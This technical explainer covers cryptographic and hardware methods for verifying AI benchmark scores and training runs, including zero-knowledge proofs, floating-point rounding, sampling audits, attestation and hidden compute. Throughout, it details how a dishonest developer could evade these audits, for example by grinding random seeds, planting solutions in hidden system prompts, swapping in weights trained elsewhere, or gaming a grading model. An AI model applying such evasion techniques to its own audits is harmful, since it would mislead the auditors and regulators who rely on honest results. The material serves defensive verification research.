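For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving takes 131 seconds. A model 104 times larger than the smallest one tested takes 8.3 times as long, because most of the work doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. In the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, softmax accounts for 56 to 64 percent of the proving time. The time for softmax depends on the length of the text and on the number of layers and attention heads (the parts of a layer that compare tokens with each other). The number of weights mainly affects the commitment, which would take about half an hour to compute at 13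 billion parameters.

These figures are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers, then added up the times according to how often each model uses the operation. For the comparison across model sizes, they interpolated the times for the non-linear operations. They did not time a trained 13-billion-parameter model answering real test questions. Even at four bytes each, the weights would take up 52 GB, more than the GPU's 40 GB of memory, so a complete run would also spend time moving them in and out. The reported times also come from a GPU that nobody else was using. When other users were active on it, they saw slowdowns by a factor of up to 70.

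### A statement that the developer helps to write

Liang and colleagues define soundness for a fixed statement, meaning that for every false statement, a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept it. In their protocol, however, the developer helps determine the statement, because it chooses the commitment before the auditor picks the test and reports the score afterwards.

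In a live audit, this difference does little harm. The auditor draws new random challenges after the developer has committed to the score and the layer outputs, so the developer can't prepare errors that will cancel. Their theorem also covers the protocol's order, in which the developer commits to the weights in step 2, the test sequences are chosen in step 3, and the developer names a score later. It limits the chance that a false score passes to about 2^−127. This limit assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so it would not hold against a quantum computer that could compute them.

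The definition also leaves the same gap as in zkDL and VeriLoRA. Pedersen commitments fit any set of weights, so plain soundness doesn't tie the score to the weights the developer holds. The theorem refers to the weights the developer committed to, which assumes that an extractor could recover them, but the paper's required properties don't include knowledge soundness, which would guarantee this.

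Liang and colleagues also want other people to be able to check the proof later. This requires replacing the auditor's random challenges with hashes, a change the theorem doesn't cover. If the hash function behaves like an ideal one, the increase in the chance of cheating would be small. A developer who computes 2^65 hashes in a year, each with a chance below 2^−209 of giving a challenge that lets a false proof pass, would succeed with probability below 2^−144.

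A later reader also needs to know that the auditor chose the test after the developer committed to the weights. As with a fresh CRS, this requires a public timestamp and a public source of random numbers, which in this case are used to select the test questions.

### The price of a 10,000-question benchmark

At 131 seconds per question, a benchmark of 10,000 questions with 512 tokens each would take

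10,000 · 131 s = 1,310,000 s,

or about 15 days on one GPU. The questions are independent, so 100 GPUs could finish in less than four hours. If each proof is around 20 MiB, as for the smaller models, the complete set would take up about 200 GB, and checking it at half a second per proof would take 83 minutes.

Running the model on these questions without a proof takes roughly 15 minutes on the same GPU, assuming the GPU reaches half its peak speed. Proving the score is therefore about 1,500 times slower. If Attestable's 53 tokens per second is its proving speed and holds for short texts, proving a 31-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark would take only 27 hours on one H100.

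A developer can save time by proving only some of the answers. It commits to the weights and publishes all 10,000 answers. The auditor then picks 300 of them at random and asks for proofs. If the developer has falsified 100 answers, which raises its score by at most one percentage point, the sample has about a 5 percent chance of missing all of them. Proving 300 answers takes 11 hours, compared with 15 days for all 10,000.

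The sample has to come from the auditor or a public source of random numbers. If the developer derived the sample from a hash of its own commitment, it would need to try only about 20 salts to find a sample that misses all the false answers.

### Long answers

Many benchmarks require an explanation or a program instead of a multiple-choice letter. A language model writes such an answer one token at a time, and South and colleagues make a separate proof for each token. The developer already has the complete text, so it can make these proofs in parallel, but the total work remains large. noze cites a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take more than 41 hours.

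The developer can prove a whole answer with a single pass of the model, because a language model computes scores for the next token at every position in a text, using only the tokens up to that point. The developer first generates the answer, then runs the model once on the question and answer together and proves that each token of the answer had the highest score at its position.

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its proving time grows with the square of the text's length. In Liang and colleagues' figures for OPT-1.3B, attention accounts for about 45 of the 59 seconds. For a text of 4,096 tokens, eight times as long, attention would take 64 times as long and the whole proof about 50 minutes. For 32,768 tokens, a length that models can reach when they reason before answering, one proof would take about two days.

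If the model's answer is a program, as in the coding benchmark HumanEval, someone also has to run it. This is easy when the developer publishes the program, because anyone can test it. To keep the program secret, the developer would have to prove that it passed the tests, which South and colleagues consider much harder. A general proof system for ordinary programs could produce that proof.

### Random answers and outside help

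Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability. A developer who controls the random seed can therefore try many seeds and produce a valid proof for one that gives the correct answer. If the model has a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly, trying 44 seeds gives the developer a 99 percent chance of finding one that works.

The auditor can prevent this by choosing the seed after the developer has committed to the weights. If the seed is public, the auditor can compute the random numbers itself, so the proof doesn't have to cover them. Alternatively, the rules can require the model to pick the most likely token each time, though the score may then differ from the performance users would experience. For multiple-choice questions, the developer can prove the probability of each correct answer and add these up, which gives the expected score without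 sampling.

When a model uses a tool such as web search during a test, the results become part of its input, and the proof shows only that the model responded to that input as stated. A developer could insert a fake search result that contains the solution, or put solutions into a hidden *system prompt*, the instructions that precede each question. The statement being proved should therefore fix the complete input, including the system prompt.

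The auditor can rerun a calculator or a program to check its results, but a website may have changed since the test. For web searches, the auditor could run the searches and record the results, though the developer would then have to wait for the auditor at every step. Alternatively, the test could use a fixed archive of web pages with a published digest.

Another model often marks open-ended answers. If that model and the answers are public, and the model gives the same result each time, anyone can repeat the marking. If the answers are secret, the proof also has to cover a forward pass of the marking model for each answer, which roughly doubles the work of proving when the two models are of similar size. The auditor should choose the marking model and its instructions, since a developer could otherwise pick a lenient marker. Even then, a developer who knows the marker in advance can train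 its model to write answers that the marker overrates. No proof can cover marking by people, so the developer has to show them the answers.

### Running the model in a secure facility

Auditors could avoid all this by running the model themselves. The developer brings the weights to a secure facility, the auditor runs the test, and the developer takes the weights away. The test takes minutes instead of days, works for models of any size, and uses the same arithmetic as the deployed model. A related option is *hardware attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. noze notes that this technology is already in use, but NVIDIA does not claim that its H100 chips protect against sophisticated physical attacks. A developer with its own data centre has the access and time to carry out such attacks.

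The facility also lets the auditor keep the questions secret, which is harder to do with cryptography. To make a proof, the developer has to run the model on the questions and therefore sees them, so they are then of little use for testing that developer's later models. South and colleagues suggest private benchmarks, for which the public sees only a hash, but the developer still sees the questions. An auditor who controls the facility can reuse the same questions for years and can follow up a strange answer immediately.

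However, a foreign government, competitor or customer who relies on the auditor's report has to trust that the auditor was honest and competent, that the facility kept the weights safe, and that the developer brought the right model. With a publicly verifiable proof, each of them can check the result on an ordinary computer, even years later, without the developer's help. The weights never leave the developer's machines, which matters most when the parties don't trust each other enough to agree on an auditor.

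For now, this advantage requires a lot of computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) considers zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models and instead proposes a method, based on techniques for running a model on private inputs, that adds only a few tokens of computation. That judgment dates from February, before Attestable and Anthropic presented their systems. If Attestable's figures hold up, it is already out of date for models with 31 billion parameters.

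A regulator that only needs to convince itself will usually do better to test the model in a facility. A proof is worthwhile when many parties have to rely on the same score. To combine the two methods, the auditor can run the full test in the facility and record the commitment to the weights it tested. The developer can later prove individual answers against that commitment, so customers can check that the answers come from the model that passed.

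## Real GPU arithmetic and frontier-scale runs

Most training proofs built so far cover arithmetic on whole numbers, where the order of additions makes no difference. GPUs round numbers as they train models, so the order can change the result. To prove how a frontier model was trained, a developer has to deal with both this rounding and the size of the run.

### Sums that depend on their order

Developers commonly train language models in *BF16*, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Just above 256, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so 257 doesn't exist. It lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on where one starts:

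- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

GPUs usually add up long sums in a 32-bit format with 24 significant digits, where the same thing happens at 16,777,216.

A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* that programmers typically can't control the order in which these threads add. The same program can therefore give different results when it runs twice on the same machine.

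### What a proof about a fixed-point copy covers

Suppose a developer trains a model in BF16, then makes a *fixed-point* copy of the run, which uses scaled whole numbers, and proves that the copy was computed correctly. The proof shows that the stated procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the copy's weights. It shows nothing about the original BF16 weights, which could have come from other data. The developer could deploy the copy instead, but would then have to do all of the training in fixed-point arithmetic.

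The two versions of a model usually give similar results for a single forward pass. In training, each update starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. If every update enlarges a difference by 0.1 percent, the difference will be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 updates.

The developer could instead restart the fixed-point calculation from the GPU's recorded weights at every update, and the auditor would accept small discrepancies. But a dishonest developer could use the full tolerance every time. With a tolerance of 10^−6 per weight and 100,000 updates, it could shift each weight by 0.1 in a direction of its choice, which is more than the size of a typical weight in a large language model.

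### A design for proving the GPU's own arithmetic

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a system to prove the floating-point calculation that the GPUs actually performed. They published the design in June 2026, and nobody has built it. Their example is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, a *dense* model, meaning every weight takes part in processing every token.

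The GPUs first have to give repeatable results, so the developer selects software routines that always add in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6 percent for texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent for texts of 8,192. Repeatable results are harder to get when the GPUs in one server split each matrix product and add up their partial results. The existing repeatable settings for this reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64 to 89 percent, so the design needs a new routine.

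The protocol then works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, the number formats, the order of additions and the random seed, and it stays secret. The developer can also commit to public limits, such as a maximum number of operations.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
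3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these roots in a chain of hashes.
4. A device that the auditor owns records hashes of the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, the developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
5. At the end, the auditor signs the last hash in the chain. Only then does it reveal a random seed, which it had committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must prove.
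6. For each selected step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs and proves that the selected values follow from the committed ones. Where the values also crossed the network, they have to match the auditor's record.

A virtual machine with special circuits for floating-point rules produces these proofs. Each circuit splits a number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are whole numbers that ordinary equations can check. In the earlier sum, 257 = 128 · 2 + 1. The remainder 1 is exactly half the spacing of 2, and 128 is even, so the rule rounds 257 down to 256. Checking a multiplication followed by an addition takes about 90 equations.

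The auditor picks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and the proof recomputes each of them in full. Freivalds' quick check of the product would usually fail an honest developer, because its two sides, A(Br) and Cr, add numbers in different orders and so round differently.

Hiding the specification brings back the problem of private architectures in Fiat–Shamir proofs, although the program that checks the specification is public and accepts only a fixed list of operations.

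zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA have all produced zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation, the backward pass of training, for models with more than a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has done this for a model with at least a million parameters, which is wrong as worded, and their own paper lists zkDL and VeriLoRA. A more detailed passage limits the claim to complete language models in native floating-point arithmetic, which is consistent with the published systems because they use fixed-point numbers. Nobody has yet demonstrated a proof whose gradients match the GPU's bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this their riskiest milestone, and they would have to redesign the protocol if it turns out to be impossible.

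### Where the savings come from

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10 percent for a training budget of $100 million, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They measured the slowdown on the smaller model, but their other figures are projections. The proving costs assume that a GPU can prove a million equations per second, which they say may be optimistic.

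They contrast this with an overhead of about 5 × 10^5, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

The two estimates are for different guarantees, because the new design leaves almost all of the run unproved. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or about 1.9 × 10^25 multiply-adds. At 90 equations per multiply-add, proving the whole run with this virtual machine would take around 5 × 10^17 GPU-hours. The training itself took roughly 10^7 GPU-hours, so a complete proof would need tens of billions of times as much computing time.

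The proposed budget for a run of 100,000 steps is $326,000. It pays for:

- 10,000 checks of a single operation
- 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass
- 100 checks of six layers in a row
- 10 checks of a full step

Proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000, but this estimate assumes only 2,048 tokens per step. A model of this size trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations over 100,000 steps would process about 150 million tokens per step. The $14,000 would therefore buy a proof of only one small slice of a step, and the auditor would also have to select slices at random.

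### Which deviations the sample misses

If a developer alters a fraction f of the entries in a matrix, k random checks miss all of them with probability

(1 − f)^k.

If the developer alters 1 percent of the entries, the probability that 4,605 checks all miss the changes is about 10^−20. The same number of checks detects a change less than 0.5 percent of the time if the developer alters only one entry in a million. In a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, those fractions are 2.7 million and 268 entries.

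Rare errors are still easy to detect if they occur in every matrix product. A full-step proof for Llama 3.1 samples about 12 million entries across more than 2,600 products. If one entry in a million were wrong in every product, the chance of missing all the errors would be about 5 in a million.

The design is also well suited to detecting most ways of exceeding a compute limit within the recorded run. A model larger than declared has weight matrices of the wrong shape, and extra steps produce extra network traffic. If a developer secretly uses twice the declared amount of data, half the training examples are missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

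Rare deviations are harder to catch and can matter just as much. If one training example in 100,000 is a secretly added test question, the auditor needs about 460,000 random checks for the same 99 percent chance of catching at least one.

A developer could also train a model on other machines and swap in its weights at a single step of the recorded run, leaving every other step genuine. The 10,610 checks in the budget cover at most 11 percent of the steps, so the swap would go undetected at least 89 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of catching a single false step by sampling is only about the number of sampled steps divided by the total number of steps. Proving every step would catch the swap, but at $14,000 per step it would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even if each proof still sampled the entries and covered only 2,048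 tokens.

An easier way to cheat is to start the recorded run from weights trained elsewhere. The basic design commits to the starting weights but doesn't prove they are random, and its designers leave that check to a later version.

The auditor must also expect honest developers to fail some checks, because large clusters sometimes produce wrong values without warning. This happens about once per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10^7 GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. Any check that covers one of them will fail, which also lets a dishonest developer blame the hardware for changes it made itself.

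One of the three researchers has since received funding through Manifund (2026), a grants website, to develop the theory further. According to the application, the project's most likely failure is that all robust protocols turn out to be too expensive and all affordable ones vulnerable to attack.

### Sumchecks with a tolerance

Bitan and colleagues instead change the sumcheck protocol to accept small rounding errors. The prover and verifier both use approximate arithmetic, and the verifier accepts if the two sides of each check differ by no more than a tolerance δ.

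Unlike in an exact sumcheck, a dishonest prover can then make its error smaller in each round. This is easiest to see in the earlier example, where the squares of 1, 3, 2 and 4 add up to 30. The calculation now uses ordinary fractions, and the challenges are random numbers between 0 and 1. The honest first message is

g₁(a) = 2a² + 8a + 10.

A prover that claims the sum is 31 can add 2(a − ½)² to this polynomial. The added term is ½ at both a = 0 and a = 1, so the new polynomial passes the check for 31. The term is close to zero near a = ½, so a challenge of 0.6 reduces the error from 1 to 0.02. Using the same trick in the next round leaves an error of at most 0.01, whatever the challenge in that round, and the verifier accepts if δ is 0.01. Any challenge between 0.4 and 0.6 in the earlier round is enough, so an error 100 times as large as the tolerance passes at least one time in five.

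The tolerance therefore has to be far smaller than the errors the auditor wants to exclude. Bitan and colleagues calculate how likely the error is to shrink over all rounds together. In their bound for ordinary real numbers, the smallest error the verifier can reliably detect grows exponentially with the product of the number of rounds and the polynomial's degree. To compensate, both parties have to calculate with many more digits than the final result needs.

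Fiat–Shamir makes the problem worse, because the prover can retry each round until the error shrinks. If a live protocol with r rounds has soundness error ε, Bitan and colleagues find that the single-round soundness error under this attack is about ε^(3/r) over the real numbers. With 25 rounds and an ε of 2^−128, that is about 2^−15, so a prover could find a helpful challenge after some tens of thousands of hashes. They also describe a cheating strategy that comes close to this bound.

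*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from single sums to layered circuits, as GKR does for exact arithmetic. The verifier accepts a result that is close enough to the exact answer and almost certainly rejects one that is too far away. The number of digits needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This may be manageable for one forward pass, but a whole training run has many millions of successive layers. After a long run, the GPU's weights may also be far from those that exact arithmetic would give, even if the developer was honest.

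Das and colleagues also have a version that keeps a witness secret, but the amount of data it sends grows almost in proportion to the witness's size. For a model with 405 billion 16-bit weights, it would send at least hundreds of gigabytes. For short proofs about hidden weights, researchers still need a polynomial commitment that remains sound with approximate values. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that approximate sumchecks will eventually replace their sampling of matrix entries, and they estimate that this change would cut their main proving overhead by a factor of 10 to 100.

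### Repeating the run

An auditor who is allowed to see the data and code can retrain the model instead of relying on a proof. To compare the results exactly, the auditor has to remove the differences that arise between GPUs. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh do this by training in higher precision than the final model needs and rounding the intermediate results (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024).

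Rounding removes most small differences, but it can enlarge those near a boundary. If one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training runs exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Their largest model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, about 3,500 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

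The method is called *optimistic* because everyone accepts the developer's claim unless an auditor who repeats the run objects. It therefore needs at least one competent and honest auditor to repeat the run. To save time, an auditor can repeat only random segments, but may then miss cheating in the others. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a *trusted cluster*, where the auditor supplies and secures the chips and the developer controls what information leaves the building.

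Similar methods exist for checking a deployed model's answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a provider that commits to all intermediate values of a forward pass and opens a few at random. For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds of proving in zkLLM. The method is faster because it replaces cryptographic soundness with an assumption, supported by experiments, that false values look different from honest ones.

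### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware attestation, in which the chip certifies which code and data it used, can cover training as well as evaluation. It avoids the arithmetic mismatch because the certificate concerns the actual run. Baker and colleagues consider this the most transparent option in principle. However, the developer could tamper with the chips, and everyone who relies on the certificate has to trust the chips' designers and manufacturers.

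Past experience gives reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protection technologies were disclosed in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing and deploying new chips for verification would take six to ten years.

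Separate monitoring devices are easier to secure and can work with existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that it is possible to verify AI development in data centres within a few years, using such devices and a data centre that all parties have inspected. The parties can also inspect software. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a system in which the parties inspect each other's code.

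| Method | What it checks | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point proof | Every step of a fixed-point run | The cryptographic assumptions |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random parts of the GPU run | The cryptography, the network device and the random selection |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The whole run, by repeating it | At least one auditor with access to everything |
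| Attested chips | Whatever the chips report | The chips' makers and their protection against tampering |

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

The June 2026 design covers only the pre-training of dense models. Many large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The operations in a step then depend on the data, so the developer can't list them all in advance. The developer would have to commit to the router's choices at every step, prove that the router chose the experts with the highest scores, and break ties by a fixed rule. The router's choices also affect the layout of the network traffic, which makes it harder to match the traffic to the committed values. However, each token uses only some of the weights, so proving a step would take much less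 computation than for a dense model of the same total size. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which don't exist yet when the developer commits to a dataset. The developer would have to fix the random seed for each answer, then prove that the version of the model at that point in training produced the answer from that seed and that the reward was computed as stated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can grade the answers. If a trained model assigns the rewards instead, that model needs its own record of training.

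### Computers the auditor doesn't know about

The auditor's network device records traffic between servers, but not between the GPUs inside one server, and it covers only data centres where it is installed. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared runs and searching for undeclared ones as separate tasks.

Power meters could show whether the chips in a known data centre use more energy than the declared work requires. Inspectors could find hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory onwards. Employees may also report violations, and large projects involve many employees. GPT-4 has 287 listed contributors, and Google's Gemini has 1,254.

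Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to be imprecise, so such measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. But even a small amount can be enough to change a model. If an auditor could account for 99 percent of 10^7 GPU-hours, the developer could still have used the other 100,000 to fine-tune the model on excluded data.
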